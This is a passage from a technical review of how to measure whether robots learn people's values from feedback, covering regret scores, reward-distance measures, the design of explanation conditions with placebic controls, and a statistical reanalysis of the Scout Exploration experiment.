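$$\text{Normalised reward} = \frac{R^*(\hat{p}) - R^*(p_{\text{worst}})}{R^*(p^*) - R^*(p_{\text{worst}})}$$

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, used a version of this score for a robot arm carrying a cup across a table. They took the 20 test movements that the learned reward rated highest, averaged their true reward, and normalised the average by the range of true rewards across all the test movements. The score depends on which plans are listed. With only the two search plans, Robot A has picked the worse one and scores 0. Adding an idle plan with a value of 0 raises its score to 0.51 for the same behaviour. Researchers therefore need to use the same list for every explanation condition.

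Researchers also have to decide how to average regret across situations. Suppose a second building has two routes that are equal on safety and exploration, but one scores 0.9 on time and 0.1 on resources, and the other scores 0.3 and 0.5. Robot A takes the quicker route, which the person slightly prefers. Robot B takes the other, for a regret of 0.07. If the researcher averages the fraction of the range lost in each building, both robots lose 50%. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) instead divides the average regret by the average range, so that choices with little at stake count for less. By that formula, Robot A loses 83% and Robot B 17%, which better reflects what the person would care about. The paper also reports worst-case regret, since a robot can have a good average despite one very serious mistake.

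All these scores apply only to the situations a researcher tests. Wilde and Alonso-Mora found that reward in training situations and reward in test situations had an average correlation of 0.44 for the moving robot, 0.48 for the car and 0.80 for the drinks task. A study should therefore measure regret on plans that the participant never saw during teaching.

### When several sets of weights fit the same behaviour

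Robot B behaved perfectly with the wrong weights because many sets of weights lead to the thorough search. Any robot that puts more than about 46% of its weight on safety will choose that search, however it divides the rest. As in the earlier rug example, choices between plans like these do not reveal the other weights. Researchers call such weights "not identifiable", meaning that even unlimited feedback of this kind would not determine them.

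Different weights can also fit the same demonstrations when people do not attend to a feature. Merker and colleagues describe someone who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup and passes a laptop at varying distances. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been concentrating on keeping the cup upright. In the noisily rational model with a separate reliability for each feature, every weight on a feature fits the demonstrations equally well when that feature's reliability is zero.

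Bad weights don't always cause bad behaviour in such cases. In one of Merker and colleagues' simulations, the demonstrator ignored the cup's height above the table, but the learned reward scored well from the start. Movements that were good on the other three features could also happen to be good on height. An experimenter who measured only normalised reward in that simulation would have found little room for an explanation to improve the score.

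The reward a learner can identify also depends on how it assumes people compare two short clips of a robot. People might prefer the clip that collects more reward, or the one that departs less from the best possible behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that if people judge by departure from the best behaviour, unlimited comparisons identify a reward with the same optimal behaviour as the true one. The usual assumption, that people compare the total reward in each clip, gives no such guarantee.

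In an experiment on explanations, the task may make it impossible for any participant to teach the robot the right weights. Researchers can check for this before recruiting anyone by having a simulated teacher that knows the true weights and makes no mistakes respond to the same kinds of proposals for the same number of rounds. If the robot still can't tell the weight on time from the weight on resources, the plans need to vary more on those two goals.

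### Distances between reward functions

With four weights on known features, comparing the weights directly is reasonable. Many robots instead learn a reward for every step, often with a neural network, and then two functions can have very different numbers and mean the same thing. One reason is potential shaping. Suppose a robot gets a bonus for entering a corridor and loses the same amount on leaving it. Along any complete route through the corridor the two cancel out, so the best route stays the same. In general, a designer can give each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$ and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

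$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

without changing which behaviour is best. Here $a$ is the action and $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a distance called EPIC that ignores such changes. It first converts each reward function to a standard form with the shaping removed. It then calculates the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of possible steps, and turns it into a distance:

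$$D_{\text{EPIC}} = \sqrt{\frac{1 - \rho}{2}}$$

Rewards that differ only in shaping or scale have a distance of 0, and opposite rewards have a distance of 1. Gleave and colleagues wanted a measure that could detect cases like Robot B, which chose well in the first building but not in the second.

A small EPIC distance provably limits regret, even in environments the researcher has not tested, but the bound contains a constant that can be very large. When all steps are weighted equally, the constant can be as high as the number of states squared, multiplied by the number of actions, which is 640,000 for a grid of 400 squares and four moves. Regret therefore shrinks to zero as the distance does, but the bound will rarely give a useful number for a small experiment.

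EPIC's calculation can also include steps that could never happen. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) objects that this tests a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are unreliable, and proposes a distance called DARD that takes into account where actions lead. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) made a stronger criticism in *STARC*, showing that EPIC gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on worst-case regret, which they define over any pair of behaviours, not just optimal ones. Their own family of distances, STARC, also takes into account where actions lead. Each distance removes every difference between rewards that leaves the ranking of behaviours unchanged, scales the results to the same size, and measures how far apart they are. STARC distances give both upper and lower limits on worst-case regret, so a large distance is evidence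 that optimising the wrong reward could do harm.

A robot that scores near the middle of the STARC scale, which runs from 0 to 1, has learned roughly as much as a random guess, not half of what people value. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) explains that almost all pairs of reward functions are about as far apart as unrelated rewards. The paper puts that distance at about 0.5. Half the distance between two perpendicular arrows of length one is 0.71, but the conclusion holds with either figure.

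A study with weights on whole plans can use a simpler version of the same idea. The researcher scores a wide range of realistic plans with both sets of weights and correlates the two lists of rewards. Unlike the cosine, this correlation accounts for how much each feature varies in the task. If resources hardly differ between plans, an error in their weight will barely lower the correlation.

Researchers who don't know the true weights often test how well the learned reward predicts new choices by the participant. A learned reward can do well on this test and still lead to bad behaviour, because the robot looks for the plans that the reward rates highest, and these may be unlike the plans in the test. Fluri and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that for any fixed level of prediction error, there are realistic sets of data on which regret is high.

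### A pass-or-fail test

*Value Alignment Verification* evaluates a robot by its regret, not by how far its weights are from the person's. The robot passes at tolerance $\epsilon$ if its regret is at most $\epsilon$ from every starting point. With $\epsilon = 0$, it must behave optimally everywhere.

For a robot that reliably picks the best plan under its own weights, and uses the same features as the person, the paper proves that any of four kinds of query is enough for an efficient exact test. The tester can ask for the robot's weights, for the reward it assigns to particular states, for the total future reward it expects from states and actions, or for its preferences between pairs of plans. Each of the person's own preferences becomes a condition on the robot's weights. For the thorough search to beat the fast sweep, the condition is

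$$0.7\,w_{\text{safety}} - 0.6\,w_{\text{time}} - 0.4\,w_{\text{explore}} - 0.4\,w_{\text{resources}} > 0$$

Robot B gets 0.25 and passes, while Robot A gets −0.13 and fails. A full test combines enough of these conditions to cover every choice in the environment.

Watching what a robot does is not enough for an exact test. A robot that is indifferent between two routes may take the right one during the test and the wrong one the next day. Asking which route it prefers would expose the indifference. However, the paper shows that a tester who can build environments can use two carefully designed ones to verify alignment across an infinite family of others.

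Such a test is easy to run when the experimenter assigns the values, because both sets of weights are recorded. The share of participants whose robot passed is also easy for readers to understand. But this share is a poor main score for a small study, because a robot that narrowly fails counts the same as one that learned nothing.

### Choosing the main score

The main score should measure what the study claims, and researchers should choose it before they see the data. Otherwise they could calculate all of these scores and report whichever one favours explanations.

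| Claim about explanations | Main score | What to fix in advance |
|---|---|---|
| The robot learns which goals matter more | Kendall's τ | Treatment of ties and of the uniform start |
| The robot learns how much each goal matters | Cosine of the estimate | Score of a robot that has learned nothing |
| The robot becomes both accurate and sure | Expected alignment | Starting belief, and the cosine of the average as a check |
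| The robot acts more as the person wants | Normalised regret on new plans | List of plans and method of averaging |
| What the robot learned will hold up elsewhere | Worst-case regret or a reward distance | Range of environments or steps |
| The robot is good enough to use | Share of robots that pass verification | Tolerance $\epsilon$ |

If the weights can be identified from the task, the cosine is the best main score for testing whether explanations help a robot learn someone's values, and normalised regret on new plans is the best second score. If they cannot, the study should use regret as its main score and claim only that explanations improved the robot's behaviour.

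## What should the explanation conditions differ in?

When the search robot proposes the direct route, it could explain the plan's purpose ("I am heading for the north stairs to look for an exit") or the plan's benefits and drawbacks ("this route saves four minutes but skips two suspicious objects"). It could report its current estimate of the person's values ("I give 60% of the weight to saving time") or its uncertainty about them ("I can't yet tell whether safety checks matter more to you than time"). It could also play an animation of what it would do in another building.

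Explaining a plan's purposes and costs helps people judge it, while showing the robot's estimate of their values helps them see what to correct. A message about the robot's uncertainty shows people where another answer would be most useful. A message can also name the goal that explains the robot's behaviour, which people would have to infer from an animation.

Uncertainty is hard to communicate well. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, found that healthcare professionals often misinterpreted the uncertainty in staffing forecasts, and that it reduced their confidence in their decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022) compared several kinds of explanation for human-agent teams and reports that confidence scores did poorly and counterfactual explanations did well. A robot that is unsure about someone's values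 has an advantage over a forecasting system, because the person can resolve the uncertainty.

### Ways to explain a reward function

The robot can present even its estimate of the weights in many forms. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) lists most of the techniques in the table below. The direct statement comes from the experiments in Sanneman's thesis. The invented example messages are for a robot that puts 60% of the weight on time, 20% on safety checks and 10% on each of the other goals.

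| Technique | Example |
|---|---|
| Direct statement of the reward | "Time 60%, safety checks 20%, exploring 10%, resources 10%." |
| Abstraction, which groups related features | "Speed 60%, thoroughness 40%." |
| Decomposition of a plan's reward | "This route scores 0.60: 0.54 for time and 0.02 for each other goal." |
| Summary of behaviour | Animations of the robot's preferred routes through three other buildings |
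| Counterfactual demonstration | "I prefer this route to that one, which checks two more objects but takes five minutes longer." |
| Rationalisation in everyday language | "I'm taking the corridor because it's the quickest way through." |
| Reconciliation with the person's view | "You seem to expect me to put safety first. I currently put time first." |

Combining techniques can matter as much as choosing between them. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* tested how well 124 people understood a program that played a simple strategy game. The explanations were bars showing the types of reward the program expected and saliency maps highlighting what it was attending to. Only people who saw both understood the program significantly better than the control group.

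The best technique also depends on the task. Sanneman varied complexity by changing the number of features in the reward, the number of tasks the person had to do at once, and the number of agents doing the work. The results suggested that direct and complete information increased workload, while abstractions were a promising compromise if they suited the domain and the user. A direct statement could work in the search task, where four percentages are easy to read, but overwhelm someone teaching a robot with twenty features.

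### Why "explanation or none" is a weak comparison

The simplest experiment gives explanations to one group and nothing to the other. If the first group's robots recover values better, the cause may be the information in the explanations, the extra time participants spent reading, or a new message keeping them attentive. The explanations may also have made the robot look more competent. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made less sense to them, regardless of the accuracy they had observed.

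Both groups need at least to see the same proposals, because a proposal is informative even without an explanation. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answer. Adding an explanation raised their confidence but not their accuracy.

Researchers can separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of its presence by using a placebic explanation, which has the form of an explanation but adds no information. The idea comes from an experiment that Ellen Langer and colleagues published in 1978, in which a researcher asked people at a library copier to let the researcher go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed to a request with no reason, 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the researcher added only "because I have to make copies".

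In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) looked for the same effect with a nutrition app and 30 participants. The app recommended a salad for a mother who disliked salad. None of the ten participants without explanations chose it, compared with four of the ten given placebic explanations and four of the ten given real ones. Eiband and colleagues concluded that studies should consider a placebic baseline.

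Their own placebo had some content, though. It told participants that the recommended meal would give the best result, because the algorithm had calculated it. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that claim rather than to the presence of a reason.

A larger experiment shows why a study should also keep the group that gets no explanation. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), 189 people practised choosing the best age to start claiming US Social Security benefits. After each practice case, everyone saw the right answer. One group also got a placebic message, such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual." Another got the reason, for example that someone with a long lifespan should file later to increase their monthly payments. Everyone then took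 a test without help.

The average test error was 2.87 years without explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.52 with informative ones. The informative group had significantly lower error than the placebic group, but its advantage over the silent group, which received no explanations, fell just short of significance (p = 0.073). The informative group also earned larger bonuses than both. With only the placebic control, the benefit would have looked like 0.53 years instead of the 0.35 measured against the silent control. Participants were about equally satisfied with the placebic and informative agents, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference in performance.

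*Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated robot. The robot first led participants on a pointless detour, then later pointed them to one exit while a crowd ran towards another. Each message group had about 60 people.

| Message | Followed the robot |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Request to follow | 22% |
| Request, "because I am a robot" | 25% |
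| Request, "because I am an emergency robot" | 32% |
| Request, "because I know the closest exit" | 44% |

The last message did significantly better than no message and than the bare request. The difference between its 44% and the 25% for the placebic "because I am a robot" was large but not significant, so the experiment does not show how much the content of the reason mattered. The group without a message also came from an earlier study, not from random assignment, so it may not be comparable with the others.

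### Four messages for the same plan

A study of the search robot could use four groups to separate these influences. Every group sees the direct route on the map and can accept or reject it.

| Group | Message | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | None | 0 |
| Placebic | "I propose this route because I weighed up time, exploring, safety checks and resources." | 14 |
| Short | "I propose this route because I give 60% of the weight to saving time." | 14 |
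| Long | "I propose this route because I give 60% of the weight to saving time, 20% to safety checks, 10% to exploring and 10% to resources. It saves more time than the careful route but checks fewer suspicious objects." | 38 |

The placebic message names the goals, which participants already know, so the short message should not gain an advantage just by reminding them of the goals. Researchers can test the placebo in a pilot by asking people to guess the robot's weights. If people guess better with the placebic message than with no message, it contains information about the weights.

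Suppose the average cosine between the true and learned weights is 0.80 in the silent group, 0.83 in the placebic group, 0.88 in the short group and 0.87 in the long group.

| Comparison | Question | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Placebic against silent | Does a message help even if it contains no information? | 0.03 |
| Short against placebic | Does knowing the robot's main weight help? | 0.05 |
| Long against short | Is the extra detail worth the extra reading? | −0.01 |
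| Short against silent | Should a designer add a short explanation? | 0.08 |
| Long against silent | Does a full explanation beat none? | 0.07 |

Researchers who ran only the silent and long groups would find the 0.07 and probably credit all of it to the information. Comparing the short and placebic groups is the best test of the argument for explanations, because their messages are the same length. The silent group is still worth including, since *Should We Trust (X)AI?* (2020) points out that a baseline without explanations is especially important when it is unclear whether explanations have any influence. The scout game had rough equivalents of the silent, short and long groups, but no placebic one.

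The long message differs from the short one in both length and information. To separate the two, a fifth group could get the short message's information written in 38 words. Length alone can have an effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that longer explanations from language models made people more confident in the answers even when the extra text did not improve accuracy. A literature review, *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), describes experiments in which longer explanations led to lower accuracy, slower responses and lower ratings.

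Longer messages also take more time. In a second experiment by Nayyar and colleagues, a verbose message added 7.47 seconds to the evacuation without persuading more people to follow the robot. If a teaching session lasts ten minutes and each round takes 15 seconds, the robot gets 40 answers. A long message that adds 7.5 seconds per round would reduce that to 26. Researchers can fix the number of rounds to test whether the information improves each answer, or fix the total time to test whether it is worth the delay.

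With a fixed number of rounds, people who read more may also study the map for longer. Keeping the buttons locked for the same number of seconds in every group evens out the minimum time but not what people look at. Rollwagen and colleagues had participants wear eye-tracking glasses, which could show whether a message draws attention to the plan or away from it.

### Detail and usefulness

Sanneman and colleagues found a way to vary how detailed an explanation is separately from how well it conveys the reward. They explained reward functions with heat maps that grouped locations or colours into regions. A map's complexity is the number of bits it keeps about the original locations or colours. A map that divides the locations into four equal-sized groups has a complexity of 2 bits, and one with eight equal-sized groups has a complexity of 3 bits.

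Distortion is the average squared error left when someone uses the map to predict the reward as well as possible:

$$D = \text{average of } (Y - \hat{Y}(Z))^2$$

Here $Y$ is the true reward, $Z$ is the region on the map, and $\hat{Y}(Z)$ is the best prediction for that region. If a region contains two squares worth 0.8 and 0.4, the best prediction is 0.6 and the distortion is 0.04. If the squares are worth 0.8 and −0.8, the best prediction is 0 and the distortion is 0.64, although the map is no simpler.

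To make the maps, they used the information bottleneck method, which looks for the groups that maximise

$$I(Y;Z) - \beta\, I(X;Z)$$

where $I(Y;Z)$ is the information the map keeps about the reward, $I(X;Z)$ is its complexity, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for detail. They also made maps that were good at conveying something irrelevant, such as a square's horizontal position. These had as much detail as the useful maps but higher distortion.

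In one experiment, participants planned a path across a five-by-five grid to collect as much reward as possible. The reward either fell steadily with distance from the best square or varied at random. In the other experiment, participants collected coloured samples whose value depended on how blue they were, either smoothly or in jumps. Each participant saw one map for each of the two reward functions in their experiment, chosen from 15 maps with between one and eight regions. They then ranked features by importance, drew the best path they could and filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a standard workload questionnaire. The analysis excluded six of the 51 people who completed the grid experiment and two of the 47 who completed the colour experiment.

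The table gives rank correlations.

| Reward function | Feature ranking and distortion | Best path and distortion | Workload and complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, random | −0.83 | −0.68 | 0.53 |
| Grid, by distance | −0.97 | −0.63 | 0.23 (not significant) |
| Colour, smooth | −0.47 | Not significant | 0.24 (not significant) |
| Colour, in jumps | −0.40 | Not significant | 0.18 (not significant) |

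People ranked the features better when distortion was low. The link between complexity and workload was weaker, but it became significant in both experiments when the analysis combined the two reward functions and allowed for differences between participants. In the colour task, some people found the best path by guessing. Participants in that task also had to apply what they learned from the map to a separate grid, while in the grid task the map was the grid itself.

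A map with one region gives people nothing to base a ranking on, which makes the strong correlations for feature ranking less surprising. The experiments also measured how well people understood a fixed reward, with no robot learning from them. In a teaching task, an abstraction can hide the error the person needs to correct. For example, "Speed 60%, thoroughness 40%" looks the same whether the robot puts 20% on safety checks and 10% on resources or the other way round.

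### Fixed or adapted messages

A fixed template uses the same wording for everyone, although its numbers can come from each robot's current estimate. Adapted messages also depend on what the participant seems to know or need. For example, the robot might talk about the goal the participant seems most mistaken about, or stop repeating what they have already corrected. This could save reading time, but two people in the same condition receive different treatments, so the experiment tests the rule for choosing messages rather than the effect of any particular message.

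Researchers should not compare people in the adapted group who got many messages about safety with those who got few. The robot chose messages in response to people's answers, so confused participants may have received more of one kind. The problem is milder with fixed templates but still exists, because poor feedback in the first round changes the numbers in the second. Saving every message at least lets researchers check how much the treatments varied.

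To test whether adaptation helps, a study can pair each person in the adapted group with someone who gets messages about the same goals in the same rounds, even though those goals were chosen to fit only the first person. The numbers in the second person's messages must come from that person's own robot, since copying the first person's numbers would make the messages false. A small study that hasn't yet shown that explanations work at all is better off using fixed templates.

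### Correct or fallible explanations

A robot's explanation of its values is correct if it matches the robot's current estimate of the person's values, even if that estimate is wrong. If the robot says it gives 60% of the weight to saving time when its estimate is really 20%, someone who puts safety first may reject quick plans in order to correct a mistake the robot has not made.

A template filled in with the learner's actual weights always gives the correct weights, so it is the right choice for testing whether accurate information can help people teach. A deployed robot's explanations may contain errors, because a language model may write them or a faulty sensor may supply the data about a route. Results with perfect messages are therefore likely to overestimate how much explanations from a deployed robot would help.

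Experiments can also hide the harm explanations do if the system is almost always right. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that people can then do well in every condition by trusting every answer. The study therefore controlled the AI's accuracy and gave all participants the same four problems. *The Response Shift Paradigm to Quantify Human Trust in AI Recommendations* (2022) combined good and poor AI with good, poor or no explanations, which separates the quality of the advice from the quality of the explanation.

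Including mistakes lets researchers check whether explanations help people notice them. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 7 and were slightly more confident when the AI's advice was correct. The gap between correct and incorrect advice was 0.04 points with explanations of uncertainty, 0.22 with explanations of the verdict and 0.16 with none. The type of explanation had no significant effect on overall confidence.

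Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report the more worrying result that well-written explanations made it harder to spot unreliable energy forecasts. But their judges were language models standing in for readers, so the result still needs testing with people. In the evacuation study, the most persuasive message was misleading, because both exits were equally far away. It would have counted as the best explanation if the only measure had been how many people followed the robot.

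Researchers can decide in advance which messages will be false, for example eight out of 40, and put them in the same rounds for everyone in the group. They should base the error rate on tests of the system they want to learn about. They can then compare recovery in this group with recovery in a group that sees only true messages, and check whether participants respond differently to true and false messages about the same plan. Researchers should test true messages alone first, because if those don't improve recovery, there is little reason to expect that a mix of true and false ones will.

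## What did the Scout Exploration experiment show?

In the scout game, robots that explained their proposals learned people's values better than robots that did not, and the difference is large enough that most doubts about the analysis would not change this conclusion. Yuan and colleagues also found that people understood the robots better with full explanations than with brief ones, but this evidence is much weaker because the result depends on how strictly one corrects for testing several differences at once.

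### The game

The participant plays a commander whose three robot scouts have to find a safe path across unknown ground. The map is a grid of 20 by 20 tiles, with the base in the bottom right corner and the destination in the top left. A tile's contents stay hidden until a scout gets close. On the way, the scouts can investigate devices that may be bombs, explore more tiles and pick up gold bricks, or skip these tasks to save time. The commander cannot steer the scouts and knows the ground only from what they observe.

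Before the game, each participant received one of seven value functions at random, written as four percentages. Four of the seven had one dominant goal, two had two equally important goals, and one valued everything except resources. The game screen showed the percentages in every group, so participants did not have to remember them. Participants earned course credit for taking part rather than money for a good score, so the experiment relied on them to adopt the assigned values willingly.

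In each round, every scout proposed a route and the commander accepted or rejected each one, so there were eight possible combinations of answers. A scout whose route was accepted followed it as far as the ground allowed. A scout whose route was rejected made a new plan with the updated weights and carried it out without asking again. Yuan and colleagues chose this rule because if scouts kept proposing routes until the commander agreed, the commander would effectively be controlling them remotely.

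The researchers estimate that planning the scouts' moves is about as complex as playing chess. The learning problem is far smaller because the four weights add up to 100%, so any three of them determine the fourth.

The scouts always proposed the plan they currently thought was best. A learner can often learn more by asking about a plan it is unsure of, but Yuan and colleagues worried that such proposals would make the scouts look unreliable and hide what they had learned. If all three scouts propose routes that ignore suspicious devices, a commander who cares about bombs can see that something is wrong.

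### How the scouts learned from a yes or no

The scouts treat each answer as a choice between team plans that include the proposed route and team plans that leave it out. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in features between the two. If the scouts' current weights are $w$, the noisily rational model gives the probability that the commander accepts as

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\, w \cdot \Delta}}$$

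The scouts then adjust the weights to make the answer they received more likely:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\,\beta\,(a - p)\,\Delta$$

Here $a$ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection, and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. With three proposals, the scouts add up the three changes. If any of the resulting weights is negative or the weights do not sum to one, the scouts move to the nearest allowed set of weights.

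Every game started with a weight of 0.25 on each goal. Suppose a scout proposes a quick route with $\Delta$ = (0.4, −0.2, 0, −0.2) for time, exploration, safety checks and resources. With equal weights, the gains and losses cancel out, so the scouts calculate a 0.5 probability that the commander will accept. If $\beta$ = 1, $\eta$ = 0.5 and the commander accepts, the weights change by 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.25 times $\Delta$, or (0.1, −0.05, 0, −0.05). The new weights are (0.35, 0.20, 0.25, 0.20). A rejection would have produced (0.15, 0.30, 0.25, 0.30).

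The scouts learn more from surprising answers. If they had been 90% sure that the commander would accept, an acceptance would have moved the weights only a fifth as far as in the example, and a rejection almost twice as far.

Yuan and colleagues call this a level-1 update. It interprets an acceptance as a sign that the commander liked the route and nothing more. But commanders know that the scouts are learning, so they may choose their answers for what the scouts will learn from them. The level-2 update takes this into account by assuming that the person is teaching. It models the probability of a set of answers $m$ as

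$$q(m) \propto e^{-\beta_2 \lVert w_m - w^* \rVert^2}$$

where $w_m$ is the estimate that the scouts would reach from those answers with the level-1 update, $w^*$ is the commander's true weights, and $\beta_2$ sets how reliably the commander picks the most instructive answers. The closer an answer would bring the scouts to the truth, the more likely a teacher is to give it.

The scouts do not know $w^*$, so they use the level-1 estimate they have just calculated in its place. They then take an extra step:

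$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \eta\, g(m) + 2\beta_2\eta^2\,\big(g(m) - \mathbb{E}[g]\big)$$

Here, $g(m)$ is the level-1 change before it is multiplied by the learning rate, and $\mathbb{E}[g]$ is its average over all the answers the commander could have given, weighted by $q$. With $\beta_2 = 1$, the weights in the example change as follows.

| Stage | Time | Exploration | Safety checks | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
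| Start | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| After the level-1 update | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| After the level-2 update | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.15 |

With a single proposal, the extra step moves the estimate further in the same direction, because the scouts use their own guess in place of the true weights. If the commander accepted the route by mistake, the scouts would move almost twice as far in the wrong direction. With three proposals, the scouts compare the commander's answers with seven alternatives, which can change the direction of the step as well as its size.

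### What each group saw

Participants in the proposal-only group saw the routes on the map with a plain description, such as "Scout 1 proposes to move along the blue trajectory". The brief-explanation group also read what the route was good for, for example that it was "in the top 1% of sampled trajectories when saving time". The full-explanation group saw the brief explanation and a panel on the plan's gains and losses and the changes in the scouts' weights. One message shown to this group was that the scout "wants to save more time at the cost of map exploration and resource collection".

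The software also adapted its wording to each participant. After every round, participants rated how satisfied they were with the proposals and explanations, and the software used the ratings to choose the next message template. It shortened explanations it would otherwise have repeated. The experiment therefore compared ways of generating explanations, so it cannot show which sentences helped.

The proposal-only group had some information about the scouts' progress. *Bidirectional Mental State Alignment for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Gao, 2022), a dissertation by one of the study's authors, describes a panel that showed all three groups the current score on each goal and an overall score weighted by the participant's assigned values. A commander could see that the safety score wasn't rising and suspect that the scouts were neglecting safety. The study therefore measured what explanations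 added to proposals and a running score, which is probably less than they would add to proposals alone.

Every two rounds, participants set four sliders to show what they thought the scouts currently valued. These answers measured their understanding of the robots, and the scouts never used them. Every five rounds, participants also answered questions about trust. The scouts used the same learner and planning rules in all three groups.

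### How well the robots learned

The table gives the main results, with recovery measured by Kendall's τ.

| | Proposal-only | Brief explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Final recovery (τ) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Change in recovery from start to end | Better (p = 0.007) | Better (p < 0.001) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Change in understanding from start to end | None detected (p = 0.776) | Better (p = 0.002) | Better (p = 0.007) |
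| Average rounds of feedback | 15.4 | 16.4 | 16.2 |
| Average playing time (minutes) | 20.8 | 22.5 | 32.3 |

Yuan and colleagues used an analysis of variance, which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, to test whether the groups differed in recovery. At the end of the game, the difference was statistically significant (F(2,132) = 11.622, p < 0.001). This F value implies that the explanation condition accounted for about 15% of the variation in final scores, a substantial effect for a sentence or two of text.

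The groups already differed a quarter of the way through the game, after about four rounds or 12 answers. At that point F was 19.086, and the condition accounted for about 22% of the variation. Yuan and colleagues report that recovery then levelled off, so the robots learned little about the order of the goals in the remaining three quarters of the game. This is possibly because the scouts kept proposing the routes they thought best, and once they could predict the commander's answers, those answers changed the weights little.

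Yuan and colleagues conclude that the robots in all three groups aligned quickly with the commander, since they ranked the goals' importance with at least 60% accuracy a quarter of the way through the game. This is generous to the proposal-only group, since guessing would be 50% accurate and the group's average was still only about 60% at the end.

They found no difference in recovery between the brief and full groups, but the extra detail may have done nothing or may have helped as much as the brief explanation did. The rounded averages and the F value imply that individual scores within a group had a standard deviation of about 0.3, which gives the gap of 0.1 a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.23.

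The effect of the extra detail on playing time is clearer. A round took about 81 seconds in the proposal-only group, 82 seconds in the brief group and 120 seconds in the full group, including the time for answering questions. The brief explanation doubled the recovery score and took almost no extra time per round. The full explanation made the game 44% longer than the brief one did, and the further improvement in recovery could be due to chance. The brief version is the better choice for a designer who only wants the robot to learn.

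Trust did not differ significantly between the groups. Yuan and colleagues point out that the scouts were certain to reach the destination and unlikely to make a catastrophic mistake, so people had little reason to distrust them with or without explanations.

### How well people understood the robots

Yuan and colleagues found that the groups differed in understanding at the 50%, 75% and 100% points of the game. In pairwise comparisons, the full group did better at all three points than both the proposal-only group (p < 0.001 each time) and the brief group (p = 0.019, 0.030 and 0.031). The brief group did better than the proposal-only group only at the end (p = 0.026).

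Comparing three groups in pairs takes three tests, and each one has a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 14%. The Holm correction keeps that chance at 5% or less. To apply it, a researcher multiplies the smallest of the three p-values by three and the middle one by two, and leaves the largest unchanged. If an adjusted value is lower than the one before it, the researcher raises it to match. A difference is significant if its adjusted value is below 0.05.

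The p-values in the table are corrected separately at each point in the game. At the end, for example, the smallest p-value, for full against proposal-only, stays below 0.003 after being multiplied by three. The middle one rises from 0.026 to 0.052, and the rule raises the largest from 0.031 to 0.052 as well.

| Point in the game | Comparison | Published p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Full against proposal-only | < 0.001 | < 0.003 |
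| 50% | Full against brief | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| 75% | Full against proposal-only | < 0.001 | < 0.003 |
| 75% | Full against brief | 0.030 | 0.060 |
| 100% | Full against proposal-only | < 0.001 | < 0.003 |
| 100% | Brief against proposal-only | 0.026 | 0.052 |
| 100% | Full against brief | 0.031 | 0.052 |

After the correction, full explanations significantly beat brief ones only at the halfway point, and brief explanations never significantly beat proposals alone. Correcting all nine comparisons across the three points together raises the p-value of 0.019 to 0.114, so the advantage of full over brief explanations is no longer significant at any point. The advantage of full explanations over proposals alone remains significant under both corrections.

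Yuan and colleagues could fairly reply that the Holm correction is stricter than necessary here. With three groups, either all three are equal or at most one pair is. The analysis of variance already guards against false alarms when all three are equal, and when only one pair is equal, only one false alarm is possible. Testing the pairs without correction is therefore defensible after a significant overall result at a given point, although this does not account for testing at three points. Two of the adjusted p-values also miss the threshold by only 0.002, and 0.052 is not meaningfully weaker evidence than 0.048. Full explanations probably did help people understand the robots better than brief ones, but confirming this would require a new experiment with one comparison at one point chosen in advance.

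The results for recovery are more robust. Gao's graph marks eight differences in recovery at p < 0.01, which is consistent with comparing each explanation group with the proposal-only group at four points. Those p-values stay below 0.03 even when multiplied by three.

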